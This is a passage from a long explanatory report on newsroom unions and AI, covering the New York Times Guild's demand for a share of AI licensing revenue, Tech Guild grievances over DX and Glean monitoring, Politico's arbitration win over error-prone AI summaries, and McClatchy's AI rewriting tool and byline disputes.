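The comparison is strong in principle but harder to apply. A resold article has an author, but it is hard to say how much one article is worth to a model trained on a whole newspaper. A common fund avoids that problem by paying everyone. But the Guild's advertising and support staff would presumably get money for articles they didn't write, and former reporters might get none even if an AI company used their work.

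Managing editor Marc Lacey responded for management in an email to NewsGuild, writing that Times journalists were among the highest paid in the industry and that their pay already rewarded them for the company's success. He added that the business had "long relied on licensing deals for revenue" and that this money let it invest in the newsroom, where it had added hundreds of roles in recent years.

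Lacey's point about investment deserves some weight, since money in a staff fund can't also pay for new reporters. His point about history is less helpful to management. If AI licensing continues an old business, the Guild can reply that writers already get a share when the Times resells their articles individually.

The company could also argue that it owns the work. Under US copyright law, an employer ordinarily owns what its staff write as part of their jobs, so the Times doesn't need a reporter's permission to license an article. But ownership determines only who may sell the work, not how much employees are paid from the sale, and the Times already shares resale income from articles it owns.

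Times chief executive Meredith Kopit Levien said that AI companies "have taken our work" and used it without permission, according to Axios' *NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity* (2026). Guild members could make a related argument, that they made that work and should be paid when someone buys it. The cases differ because the Times paid its staff salaries to produce the articles, while the companies it is suing, by its account, simply took them.

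Uncertain revenue is a weaker objection, because under a percentage share the company would owe nothing in a year when it earned nothing from licensing. Licensing deals do expire, and The New York Times Company (2026) listed its ability to maintain and grow licensing revenue among the risks it described to investors. That uncertainty would be a good reason to refuse a fixed bonus or a permanent raise.

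### What the Times earns

The Times signed its first AI licensing deal with Amazon in May 2025. The multiyear agreement covers the newspaper, its cooking app and The Athletic, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). Amazon can use the content to train its models and offer article summaries through Alexa, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon*.

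The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon would pay the Times $20 million to $25 million a year, or nearly 1% of the Times's 2024 revenue. Neither company announced the price. The Greek newspaper To Vima republished the report as *Amazon to pay New York Times at least 20 million a year*.

The company's accounts combine licensing with other income, so they can neither confirm nor rule out that figure. In the first quarter of 2026, "affiliate, licensing and other" revenue was $68.5 million, about $5 million more than a year earlier, before the Amazon deal. The company attributed the increase mainly to licensing. If Amazon spread its payments evenly, they would be $5 million to $6.25 million a quarter, so the reported price is plausible, but other licensing deals could also have contributed to the increase.

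*The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers* (Owen, 2026) reported that licensing revenue rose again in the third quarter, but the company again gave no separate figure for AI. Any estimate of what the Guild's proposal is worth therefore depends on the price the Journal's sources gave.

### What the Times spends on its lawsuits

The Times is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, an AI search company, for copyright infringement. The Times spent $3.8 million on generative AI litigation in the third quarter of 2026 and has spent $36.7 million since it began reporting these costs separately in 2024, according to Owen. That averages about $13.3 million a year over 11 quarters. Quarterly spending varies, and was only $2.4 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to TheWrap's *The New York Times Tops 12 Million Subscribers for First Time*.

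Kopit Levien gave a much lower total in June 2026, telling Axios that the company had spent $20 million over two and a half years. Subtracting third-quarter spending from the earnings total leaves $32.9 million by the end of June. The earnings total is better to use because the company reports it to investors.

### What 25% would mean for each employee

The payments would depend heavily on what the company could deduct before calculating the staff's share. TheWrap reported that the Guild asked for 25% of "any net revenue," but did not report how the proposal defined "net." The company might be able to deduct only the direct costs of a deal, such as an agent's commission. Management could ask for a broader definition that included the costs of lawsuits and of building products for AI companies.

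The estimates below rest on several assumptions:

- Amazon pays $20 million or $25 million a year, and the Times has no other AI licensing income.
- The fund pays equal shares to 1,500 Guild members. Former employees, managers and The Athletic's staff get nothing.
- All of Amazon's payment counts, including the part for The Athletic's work.
- Legal costs are either the average since 2024 or four times the cost in the latest quarter.
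- There are no other deductions, and the amounts are before tax.

| Deducted each year | Per member if Amazon pays $20 million | Per member if Amazon pays $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3,333 | $4,167 |
| $13.3 million (average legal costs) | $1,117 | $1,950 |
| $15.2 million (latest quarter times four) | $800 | $1,633 |

Without deductions, 25% of $20 million is $5 million, or $3,333 for each of 1,500 people. If the company first subtracts $13.3 million in legal costs, $6.7 million remains. The staff's share is then $1.675 million, or $1,117 each, about a third as much. Every $1 million the company deducts costs each member about $167.

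The payment could even be zero at first if a clause let the company recover its earlier lawsuit costs before paying staff. If Amazon began paying in June 2025, in equal monthly amounts, it would have paid between $26.7 million and $33.3 million by the end of September 2026, less than the $36.7 million the Times had spent on lawsuits since the start of 2024.

Management could defend deducting legal costs by arguing that the lawsuits protect the licensing business. If courts let AI companies use journalism without paying, Amazon would have less reason to renew. On this view, staff who benefit from the licenses should share the cost of defending them.

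The Guild would have a good reply, based on the company's own accounts. The New York Times Company excludes AI litigation costs from its adjusted operating profit because, it says, they come from "discrete, complex and unusual proceedings" and don't reflect the ongoing business's performance. The company would find it awkward to exclude these costs when reporting its performance to investors but subtract them when calculating what staff have earned. The lawsuits also aren't against Amazon, so they are not a direct cost of the Amazon deal.

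For a member on $65,000, the minimum salary in the last contract, management's proposed 3% raise would be worth $1,950 in its first year. The AI payment would be larger if the company deducted nothing, and about the same or smaller if it deducted average legal costs. But the fund would be a poor substitute for higher pay, because a raise continues and later raises build on it, while payments from the fund would stop when the licensing income did.

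The Times could afford the fund, which would cost $5 million to $6.25 million a year even without deductions. The company's net income in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $97.4 million, according to Katz (2026), in *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines*. In the first quarter it spent $56.3 million buying back its own shares. Still, if a new journalist costs $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, which is only a guess, the money for the fund could instead pay for 33 to 42 jobs. Some Guild members might prefer those jobs to a check, though management hasn't offered to guarantee it would spend the money on hiring.

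### Le Monde's arrangement

The French newspaper Le Monde already gives its staff journalists the percentage of AI revenue that the Guild wants. They receive 25% of the revenue from its deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta as a yearly bonus, according to Brooker (2026), in *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive*. The OpenAI deal, from March 2024, covers training and answers in ChatGPT, while the Perplexity deal covers only answers. The Meta deal lets Meta's AI assistant use Le Monde's articles in real time, with links.

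Brooker describes the 25% as a share of revenue, without the word "net," and it has no ceiling, according to *Some French publishers are giving AI revenue directly to journalists*. A similar rule would produce the highest payments in the table if applied to the Amazon deal, and payments per person might be higher still if only journalists qualified, as at Le Monde. Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, called the revenue "significant" but gave no amount, so the size of the bonuses is unclear.

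Dreyfus also said he saw no drawbacks to the deals so far and wanted competitors to sign their own, so that they could afford to hire journalists. Le Monde's experience suggests that a publisher can share the income and still find licensing worthwhile. It doesn't show that the Times would accept the same terms voluntarily, because French publishers operate under a different law.

### A share required by French law

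French law gives publishers "neighboring rights," which let them charge platforms for using their articles online. Journalists are entitled to an "appropriate and equitable" part of that income. If a publisher and its journalists can't agree on the amount, a state commission can set it.

The commission did so on April 1, 2026 for Elo Presse, a trade magazine publisher. The journalists' union asked for 50%. The company proposed 25% and wanted to exclude a settlement it had received from Google. *DECISION N° 2026/04* (Commission droits d'auteur droits voisins, 2026) set the share at 25% but included the settlement.

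The decision concerns payments from platforms such as Google and Facebook, and Elo Presse had no commercial licenses from the collecting society that negotiated for it. It is therefore not a precedent for AI licensing, but it addressed three problems that the Times and the Guild would also face:

- Deductions: the commission based the share on the neighboring rights income Elo Presse received, and listed no costs to subtract. The company had told it that revenue was falling and that it had invested more than €150,000 in its websites.
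- Recipients: the two sides agreed to divide the money without regard to rank. Part-time staff get an amount based on their working hours. People who have left since the law took effect in October 2019 get a share for the time they worked there.
- Settlements: Google's agreement with Elo Presse stated that it was not a license, but the commission counted the money anyway.

Whether the Guild's share includes settlements could matter a great deal at the Times. If OpenAI paid $100 million to end the Times's lawsuit, a quarter of that would be $25 million, or $16,667 for each Guild member. But the Guild's proposal, as reported, covers revenue from licensing content, and the company could argue that compensation for past copying isn't licensing revenue. If the contract let the company deduct legal costs but excluded settlements, staff would help pay for the lawsuits but get no share of any settlement.

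The Guild would also need a way to check the company's figures. At Elo Presse, the union complained that it didn't know how much the platforms had paid, and managers said the collecting society sent them statements but not the agreements. The only public price for the Times's Amazon deal comes from unnamed sources. A revenue share would be hard to enforce unless the union, or an independent accountant, could see the contract and the deductions.

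### The lack of an American precedent

No US newsroom union appears to have won a percentage of its employer's AI licensing revenue. Most have never seen the terms of their employers' deals, according to *Some French publishers are giving AI revenue directly to journalists*. Unlike French journalists, American journalists have no right to a share, so they have to bargain for one. The closest American example may be at the Times itself, which, according to Aronow, pays writers when it resells their articles.

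The Guild has reason to hurry while the lawsuits are unresolved, since management may become less willing to promise a quarter of the proceeds once it knows how large they are. Aronow argued that unions should get AI protections now because it would be easier "while these companies are still small," but that is a weaker reason, since Amazon is already large.

The two sides could also choose a fixed payment. Some French agreements give journalists several hundred euros a year instead of a percentage. At the Times, $500 for each of 1,500 members would cost $750,000 a year, and nobody would have to define "net." But members would still get only $500 if the Times signed a much larger deal with another AI company.

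## The Times Tech Guild and AI monitoring of staff

While the Times newsroom bargained over AI, the company's technology staff were trying to enforce their existing contract. In May 2026 their union, the Times Tech Guild, accused the company of using two software tools, DX and Glean, to monitor members' performance.

The Tech Guild is a separate bargaining unit of about 700 software engineers, designers, data analysts, and product and project managers who build the paper's websites and apps. It is the country's largest union of tech workers with bargaining rights, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NY NEWSGUILD, NY TIMES REACH TENTATIVE DEAL ON HISTORIC FIRST TECH CONTRACT*.

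### A first contract with an AI committee

The technology staff announced their union in April 2021, and the Times refused to recognize it voluntarily. The staff voted to unionize in March 2022 and began bargaining that July. They still had no contract on November 4, 2024, the day before the presidential election, when they began an eight-day strike. The two sides held no bargaining sessions during the strike, according to the Times Tech Guild's *Let’s build the future of journalism together*. The union announced a tentative agreement on December 11, and members ratified it eight days later with 93% in favor.

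The New York Times Tech Guild's tentative contract is for three years, which would take it to about the end of 2027 (TheWrap, *New York Times Tech Guild Reaches Tentative 3-Year Deal*). The contract has a just-cause rule and a grievance and arbitration procedure. It also guarantees raises (Peters, 2024, *NYT tech workers win tentative union contract after election week strike*).

The union lists "Generative AI protections" among its gains. The only protection the NewsGuild has described is a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence," which must meet twice a year if the union asks. The contract may say more about AI, but that description includes no limits on managers' use of AI and no requirement that they follow the committee's advice.

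Management offered the newsroom this language in February 2026. Isaac Aronow of the newsroom's bargaining committee told NewsGuild that colleagues in the Tech Guild had already warned against it. The Tech Guild members said it did not address their concerns because it didn't require the union's agreement and lacked strict enforcement.

### What DX and Glean do

DX measures how productively a company's software engineers work. One of its main measures is the number of pull requests each engineer completes per week. A pull request is a set of code changes that an engineer submits for colleagues to review before merging it into the shared version. DX can count merged pull requests in the system where a company stores its code, or ask engineers to estimate their own average. Its periodic reports cover the previous 12 weeks.

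DX combines this count with three other measures: an index of developers' experience, the percentage of changes that cause failures, and the share of time engineers spend on new features instead of maintenance. The combination is meant to stop a company from pursuing speed at the expense of quality. Customers can compare their results with figures from more than 500 companies in DX's *Core 4 Benchmarks*, and also with specific competitors or parts of the industry.

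Newer DX reports identify which pull requests contain AI-generated code, according to Atlassian, the software company that owns DX. They also help managers see what engineers spend on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. It is unclear whether the Times uses these reports.

Glean is an AI assistant that searches a company's internal material, including wikis, Google Docs, emails and documents on GitHub, a site for storing code. An engineer might ask it why a colleague built a feature a certain way. A manager could also ask what that colleague had contributed lately, and Glean could draw on draft documents and comments that the colleague never meant as a record of performance.

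The union calls both Glean and DX AI programs. The description fits Glean better, because DX's basic measures, such as counts of pull requests, require no AI. The Tech Guild's AI clause covers only *generative* AI, so it may not apply to those measures.

### The grievances and the company's reply

On May 21, 2026, the union brought two grievances under the Tech Guild's contract and filed a charge with the labor board. In the grievances, the union accused management of using AI programs to monitor members' performance and of failing to notify the union, according to NewsGuild of New York.

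*The AI fight brewing inside The New York Times* gives the most detailed account. In it, Sato interviewed Benjamin Harnett, a software engineer and chair of the Tech Guild's generative AI committee. Harnett said the company had introduced DX to improve developers' experience and measure the company as a whole, but that in the few months before the grievances, managers had begun applying its benchmarks to individuals. In disciplinary meetings, he said, managers told employees how many pull requests they had completed and how far that was below an industry standard. Harnett called this "a de facto quota."

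The accusation about Glean is more tentative. The Tech Guild told Sato that the style and format of recent disciplinary notices suggested managers had used Glean to write them. This evidence is weak because disciplinary notices tend to sound alike and a company may use a template. Harnett also said that Glean produces falsehoods and can send people on "wild goose chases," which would be a serious problem if managers relied on it for discipline.

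A Times spokesperson said the company disagreed with how the grievances described the situation and would respond through its "normal contractual process." The Times did not answer Sato's questions about how it uses the two tools, and the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that managers quoted DX figures to individual employees.

### Did the Times have to notify the union?

The union says the contract requires the company to notify employees and bargain with them, but has not publicly quoted the clause, whose wording an arbitrator would examine first.

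The company could point out that it announced DX to its staff. The union would probably reply that telling employees is different from notifying their union, and that the announcement described a different use. An engineer who hears that DX will measure the whole company has little reason to object, but might object strongly to having the figures read out in a disciplinary meeting.

If the clause requires notice of new tools, the company may have complied when it introduced DX, provided the union received the announcement. If it requires notice of changes in how managers monitor staff, the union has a better case. This distinction is likely to come up often with workplace software, because a company can start using a product it already owns for a new purpose.

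### Could managers measure individuals?

DX itself advises against using pull requests this way. Its framework marks the measure ["Not at individual level."](DX)

Abi Noda of DX told Beck in *Developer Productivity Metrics* that the company builds this rule into its product. In a later newsletter, DX called criticism of the measure "entirely fair at the individual level," because pull requests differ in size, complexity and value.

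Suppose one engineer spends a month finding out why the Times app crashes on certain phones, then fixes it with a single pull request. In the same month, a colleague corrects the wording on 20 buttons in 20 pull requests. The colleague ranks far ahead by number of pull requests. Staff who know that managers are counting can also raise their totals by splitting one change into five.

If Noda's description is right, it is unclear how Times managers got figures for individuals. They may have calculated them from the underlying data, which customers can export to other software, or counted the pull requests in the code system themselves. The source would matter to an arbitrator because a grievance about DX would be weaker if the figures came from somewhere else.

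Harnett gave the example of an employee who completed one pull request a week and was told this was 25% below the industry standard. DX's published benchmarks range from about three to five and a half a week, so one a week would be at least two-thirds below them. Harnett was probably speaking loosely, or the managers may have used another comparison. Either way, an employee facing discipline should be able to find out which companies the figure came from and whether their engineers do similar work.

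DX's advice to customers doesn't bind the Times, so none of this proves that the company broke its contract. Managers normally have the right to judge how much work people do, and they could look up an engineer's pull requests without DX. The union's case depends on the contract's terms on privacy, monitoring and job descriptions. The union could argue that a quota adds a requirement that isn't in anyone's job description. The company could answer that it never set a quota and that the count was only one piece of evidence.

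The just-cause rule may be more useful to an employee who has already received a warning, because the company would have to justify it. A low count on its own would be poor evidence of bad work, but it would be a reasonable basis for a manager to look at what the engineer had been doing. If the manager didn't look, an arbitrator could cancel the warning without deciding whether the Times may use DX.

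### Did a person make the decision?

According to Harnett, people held the meetings and read out the figures, and the union has not claimed that software decided to discipline anyone. But a manager can make the final decision and still rely on a tool for most of the judgment.

For example, a manager might ask Glean for a list of an engineer's missed deadlines and paste it into a warning. If the list mixed up two projects, the union could show that the engineer had met the deadlines and ask an arbitrator to withdraw the warning. If the list was accurate, the union would have a harder case, because it would need a clause that barred managers from drafting discipline with AI or required them to reach their own conclusions first. It has not cited one.

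The union would also have to prove that the manager used Glean. The best evidence would be the manager's searches and drafts, which only the company is likely to have.

### The request for information

The union first asked the Times on March 26 about its past, current, planned and contemplated uses of AI, and their effects on employees and workflow. It asked again on April 22 and May 6, and filed the charge when it had received no answer by May 21. The NLRB's *The New York Times Company* (2026) lists the allegation as "Refusal to Furnish Information." The union filed a separate charge over similar requests from the newsroom.

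The Times said it would answer "in due course," as it had with more than 80 other information requests from the Guild in recent years, according to Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*. That record is relevant, but an unreasonable delay can also break the law. Eight weeks passed between the first request and the charge, which might be reasonable for a full history of AI at a large company but seems long for the DX figures behind a warning an employee had already received.

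A labor board decision from the same month supports the narrower request. The board ruled that a Florida gaming and entertainment company had broken the law by not letting a union view video of an incident that led to the discipline of two employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). The union needed the video to represent them in the grievance process. DX figures and AI-drafted notices could likewise help the union represent employees in grievances at the Times. The decision gives less support to questions about uses the Times is only considering, which managers called "speculative" when the newsroom asked in February.

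In June the board's docket still listed the Tech Guild's charge as open, with no entries after the filing. Investigations usually end within 14 weeks, which in this case would have been by late August. Neither side has announced a result since, and no arbitration ruling or settlement on the grievances has been publicly reported. If the union won on the charge, the likely remedy would be an order to provide the information, and the union would still need a grievance to stop managers from using DX figures in discipline.

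### Discussion without limits

A committee that meets twice a year is poorly suited to a tool whose use changes within a few months. Refusing to meet would be the clearest breach of the AI clause as the NewsGuild describes it.

The Tech Guild had to rely on parts of the contract that aren't specifically about AI. Its parent union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), recommends considering this approach. It publishes a factsheet on using existing contract language against new technology and a template for requesting information about AI. A clause on monitoring can cover simple counting software that a clause on generative AI would miss. But the union has to persuade an arbitrator that general wording covers a use the negotiators may never have discussed.

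The dispute gives newsroom staff a reason to want protections beyond the committee, because managers have encouraged them to use Glean too. The Times Guild is seeking protection against the use of AI in performance reviews.

An effective limit could bar managers from citing software counts of an individual's output in discipline and require them to show employees any AI-generated material they relied on. Managers could still use DX to check whether slow testing was holding up a whole team. This would fit what Harnett told Sato, that the union did not oppose all use of AI but wanted workers to have a say in it. The company might object that it would have to ignore a sign that an engineer was doing very little. But the manager could still read the engineer's code, talk to colleagues and base any discipline on the findings.

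## Politico and McClatchy: what happened when unions invoked AI clauses

The Times Tech Guild had to challenge AI monitoring mostly with general contract language. Journalists at Politico, a political news site, had a clause specifically about AI and won their case before an arbitrator. Unions at McClatchy, a chain of about 30 local newspapers, invoked clauses on bylines and advance notice against a single AI tool. Within days, Sacramento staff were keeping their bylines off the tool's stories, but the unions' grievances over advance notice have produced no public result.

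### Politico's clause and the two products

The PEN Guild represents journalists at Politico and its energy publication, E&E News. It formed in 2021 and ratified its first contract in 2024. The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes two main requirements in the contract's AI article:

- Notice and bargaining: Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that "substantively materially impact job duties or could lead to layoffs."
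- Standards: any AI used in newsgathering must meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

The standards requirement applies however much notice the company gives.

In August 2024, Politico published AI-written coverage of the Democratic National Convention in a homepage feature called Live Summaries. It used the feature again for the vice-presidential debate that October. In March 2025, it launched Capitol AI Report-Builder, developed with the company CapitolAI. The tool generated 500-word policy reports, with headlines and citations to journalists' articles, for Politico Pro subscribers.

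Both products made mistakes. One live summary used the phrase "criminal migrants," which Politico's stylebook bars. The Report-Builder treated Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as current law, and it invented lobbying causes for groups that don't exist, according to The NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025).

The union filed its first grievance in August 2024, so it must have added the Report-Builder later. Politico used Live Summaries again in October, while the grievance was still open.

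### The arbitrator's decision

*AI in Court* (Reiber, 2025), an article on the website of the Boston Democratic Socialists, reported Politico's defense as union members described it. Politico at first argued that the summaries "were just transcripts" and didn't affect reporters' jobs, since reporters don't transcribe events. It also argued that the journalists' contract didn't cover either tool because the company's technology and business staff had developed them.

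Accepting the argument about who built the tools would have let a publisher avoid almost any newsroom AI rule by having another department build the software, even if the output appeared on the homepage.

After a hearing on July 11, 2025, the arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26. He found that Politico had given the union neither the required notice nor a chance to bargain over either product. He also found that no editor had reviewed the output. Live Summaries had gone onto the homepage outside the normal content system, and Politico had not corrected their errors. The union had earlier accused the company of quietly removing mistakes, so the finding about errors probably means Politico published no corrections.

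The standards requirement covers only AI used in newsgathering, so the arbitrator had to decide what that word meant. According to TokenRing (2025), he wrote that it was "difficult to imagine a more literal example of newsgathering" than capturing a live feed in order to summarize and publish it. The quotation is consistent with his ruling, but it doesn't appear in the union's announcements, and TokenRing's article is syndicated and of uncertain reliability.

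The union has publicized another line more widely, in which the arbitrator wrote that AI, "as used in these instances," could not yet rival human accuracy and reliability. That judgment concerned tools from 2024 and early 2025, and it may carry little weight in a dispute over a better model. The finding on notice will last longer because Politico would have broken the notice requirement even if every summary had been perfect.

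Most of the public information about the ruling comes from the side that won, but Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris, did not dispute the findings in a statement to staff. They said they respected the decision and would follow through on their commitments, and that Politico did "not plan on being left behind." They did not mention withdrawing either product. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reproduces the statement in full.

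### The remedy at Politico

The two sides then negotiated for about six months over what Politico should do. In May 2026 the company agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The union did not report any payment to its members.

This went further than the notice requirement alone would have justified. If Politico's only violation had been failing to give notice, it could have given 60 days' notice, bargained and relaunched both products. But it would also have had to add human oversight, and having an editor check each report would have made the Report-Builder slower and more expensive, which may help explain why the company gave it up. A union with only a notice clause would probably have had less leverage.

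The ruling binds only Politico and the PEN Guild. Another arbitrator could find it persuasive but would have to apply the wording of a different contract.

### McClatchy's content scaling agent

Early in 2026 McClatchy began introducing a tool that it calls a content scaling agent, or CSA, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* obtained screenshots that show how it works:

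1. A journalist enters links to one or more articles on McClatchy websites.
2. The journalist picks up to five target audiences and a length, from 200 to 1,500 words.
3. The tool writes a new version in the newspaper's style. It can be a bulleted "What to Know" summary, a video script, or an explainer with phrases chosen to do well on Google.
4. A person reviews the result before publication.

On April 9, for example, the Miami Herald published a story of nearly 1,100 words by Howard Cohen about the supermarket chain Publix, which might retire the scales customers have used for decades to weigh themselves. Eight days later, the paper published a 212-word version in bullet points, with a link to Cohen's story and a notice about AI.

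Eric Nelson, then McClatchy's vice president of local news, told staff on March 17 that the company needed "more stories" and "more inventory." He said the tool could help a story reach new audiences, and that some of the new versions had done better than the originals. He also warned that "defiant" journalists would fall behind.

Some McClatchy staff first learned from their own websites that the company was rewriting stories with AI. Kristine Sherred, a food reporter at The News Tribune in Tacoma, found a reworked version of a colleague's story about a golden retriever that rides in a motorcycle sidecar. She told Columbia Journalism Review that it was a test "happening with our work" and that nobody had informed the staff (*The Fight over AI at McClatchy*, 2026). The rewrite did not carry the original reporter's byline, according to a Northwest Labor Press article quoted in Phillips's *AI,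 meet CBA*.

### Why reporters wanted their names off

By March the main dispute was that McClatchy wanted reporters' names on stories that software had rewritten. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter and vice chair of the union at The Sacramento Bee, told The New York Times that putting a byline on a story she had not written "feels like a lie." The NewsGuild's *AI fight explodes + Guild job opening*, which quotes the remark, also describes an AI-generated article that confused the experiences of different women who had accused a politician of harming them. A reporter whose name was on such a story could lose sources' trust because of the software's mistake.

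Lange, who has written about domestic violence and sexual assault, told TheWrap that she did not want to have to warn a trauma victim that their story might end up in "a glorified chatbot." Removing her byline would not prevent that, because editors could still put the story through the tool.

The labels on CSA stories in spring 2026 varied with the union contract, as CJR and TheWrap found:

| Newspaper | Union position | Label |
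|---|---|---|
| Sacramento Bee | Contract with AI terms and a right to withhold bylines | "Edited by" a named editor, "story produced with AI assistance" |
| Centre Daily Times, Pennsylvania | No union | "Reporting by" the reporter, "Produced with AI assistance" |
| Miami Herald | Contract that gives reporters some control over bylines | "Produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter |

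All three labels disclosed the use of AI. The Centre Daily Times label was accurate, since the reporter had done the reporting, but readers could easily have assumed that the reporter had also approved the new version. The Bee's label named the editor responsible. The Herald's label shows that a reporter's name may still appear on the page even under a contract with byline rights.

### Management's case for the bylines

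Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, said labels crediting AI played down the "blood, sweat and tears" of the people who did the reporting. In her view, the tool only reformatted their work. She said reporters in Wichita and Raleigh had chosen to put their bylines on CSA stories because they substantially reworked the drafts.

Nelson gave a commercial reason. Changes to Google's algorithms had greatly reduced publishers' traffic, and he thought reporters' names would show Google that the stories had "authority."

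Vetter's argument about credit is reasonable, and it supports naming the original reporter somewhere on the page. A "based on reporting by" line that links to the first story would do that without suggesting that the reporter wrote the summary. A byline is also fair for someone who has rewritten the draft and stands behind it. Neither argument justifies using the name of a reporter who refuses. Nelson's reason arguably supports the reporters' case, because if Google gives weight to a journalist's name, McClatchy is using the journalist's reputation as well as the article.

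Vetter also pointed out that the company owns the work. If a contract let reporters remove their bylines, she said, an editor could rework the story and put their own name on it. If the contract didn't, "we're going to use their name." So a byline right let reporters keep their names off a CSA story, but McClatchy could still publish it.

Bryan Clark, an opinion writer at the Idaho Statesman, told CJR that reporters feared falling behind in page views, which newsroom leaders track, if they kept their names off AI-generated stories. The right to withhold a byline is therefore more useful if the contract also bars penalties for using it.

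McClatchy also changed its disclosure rules. From April 7, the tool no longer automatically added an AI notice to the explainers it generated for Google, so journalists had to add it themselves. That month, the company also removed the AI guidelines from the Herald's website. Vetter had said that stories reporters substantially reworked might not need an AI label.

### Withholding bylines in practice

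The Sacramento Bee's union had ratified its contract in February. It learned about the tool on March 20, after managers asked some reporters to use it, and requested a meeting that day. On March 27, 31 of the union's 35 members told managers in a letter that they would withhold their bylines from CSA stories, under a provision that lets reporters do so in advance as a protest. On April 1, executive editor Chris Fusco agreed that the paper would not add their names, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*.

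The Bee's staff got this result five days after their letter. They didn't need an arbitrator because they refused in advance and any breach would have been visible on the website. By May, reporters at several other McClatchy papers were refusing too. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that managers in many unionized newsrooms honored the refusals and used editors' names instead.

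The journalists at the Centre Daily Times had no union contract to invoke. After McClatchy began putting their bylines on AI-written stories, all seven asked the company to recognize a union, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*. By August, they had a contract with a byline right. The New York Times Guild is seeking a similar right for stories that involve AI.

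On October 28, 2026, journalists at the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, two Ohio newspapers owned by USA TODAY Co., used their right to withhold bylines to protest DeeperDive, a chatbot that generates AI summaries of the papers' coverage. For 14 days, including the November election, they kept their names off stories that featured it. In October, DeeperDive had replaced a murder suspect's name with that of the reporter covering the case, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026). The union said the tool broke the company's rule that a person must check computer-generated content, and asked the company to pause it. The Ohio reporters gave up more than those in Sacramento because they lost credit for articles they had written themselves. Neither side had announced a pause or a settlement by early December.

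### The grievances over notice

In April the unions at the Miami Herald, The Sacramento Bee and The Kansas City Star filed grievances over how McClatchy had introduced the CSA. The Idaho Statesman's union and the Washington State NewsGuild, which represents staff at four McClatchy papers, did the same. The unions said the company had broken contract provisions that require advance notice of a major technological change. Mills Rodrigo reported that such provisions normally require 30 days' notice.

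McClatchy has not answered the grievances in public. It could argue that the CSA was not a major change, because its papers had already been publishing AI summaries and had used a bot for real estate stories since 2021. The unions could respond that the new tool turns any reporter's article into several stories for different audiences. They could also cite Nelson, an executive who called it "a powerful addition to our toolbox" and warned staff not to fall behind on it, as evidence that the company did not consider the tool minor.

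The Bee's union may have the easiest case. TheWrap described the union's contract as requiring notice of a new generative AI tool. If that is the wording, an arbitrator would not need to decide how large the change was. The Politico clause required a harder judgment about how much a tool affected people's jobs, which the company had made in its own favor.

Neither McClatchy nor the unions had announced a ruling or settlement by early December, more than seven months after the first grievances. Even a win may disappoint the unions. An arbitrator could order McClatchy to withdraw the tool and give the required notice, but the company could then reintroduce it a month later unless the contract also requires bargaining or sets standards for the output. The main benefit might be that McClatchy gives proper notice of its next tool.

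### The cost of delay

At Politico, about 21 months passed between the first grievance and the agreement to shut down both products. The hearing came after roughly 11 months, the ruling took another four and a half, and negotiations over the remedy took the rest. The union won its case about election coverage long after the 2024 election. The Report-Builder apparently remained available until the settlement, about 14 months after its launch.

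In labor relations, managers may usually carry out a decision while the union contests it. This gives the company a considerable advantage in disputes over AI tools, because it can change the software, drop it or build other products around it before an arbitrator hears the case. A ruling also comes too late for readers who have already seen an inaccurate summary.

A union could ask for a clause that suspends a new AI tool until an arbitrator rules. Employers would object, with some reason, that the union could then block almost any software for a year by filing a grievance. A more realistic clause might suspend the tool for 30 days and guarantee a quick hearing on whether the company gave notice, which usually depends on a few dates and emails. The arbitrator could take longer to rule on accuracy and ethics.

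### Layoffs at McClatchy

McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionized workers at 17 publications on September 10, 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future*. No one had announced a decision on the grievances by then. The Miami Herald lost about a quarter of its newsroom. At the Idaho Statesman, ten of 18 reporters and three of four editors lost their jobs.

The Bee's contract says introducing AI cannot "directly" lead to layoffs. Lange said the word left a lot of wiggle room. The contract the Idaho and Washington papers ratified in July is stronger because it bars McClatchy from using AI to replace staff. Clark, whom the Statesman had just laid off, said the union would go to arbitration quickly if the company tried.

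Proving the cause of a layoff would be hard here too. A person close to McClatchy's executives told The New York Times that AI had not driven the cuts and blamed "business performance in some areas." The company told the Idaho union that an inability to pay wages was not the reason for them. *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that on November 6 the company's chief operating officer, Jeff Dorsey, told staff about Project Catalyst, a plan to automate "non-core as well as core functions." A union could use Dorsey's remarks to argue that the company had planned to replace people with software. But McClatchy could cite a 17% fall in paid digital subscriptions over a year as a separate reason for cutting staff.

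McClatchy could also stop doing some of the work. In Tacoma it laid off the reporter who covered city hall and local schools. The CSA rewrites existing articles, so it can't attend council meetings or question officials as that reporter did. If nobody covers city hall, McClatchy can argue that AI has replaced no one there, even if it spends the savings on AI.

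## What other newsrooms agreed: Reuters, the Texas Tribune and others

### Reuters

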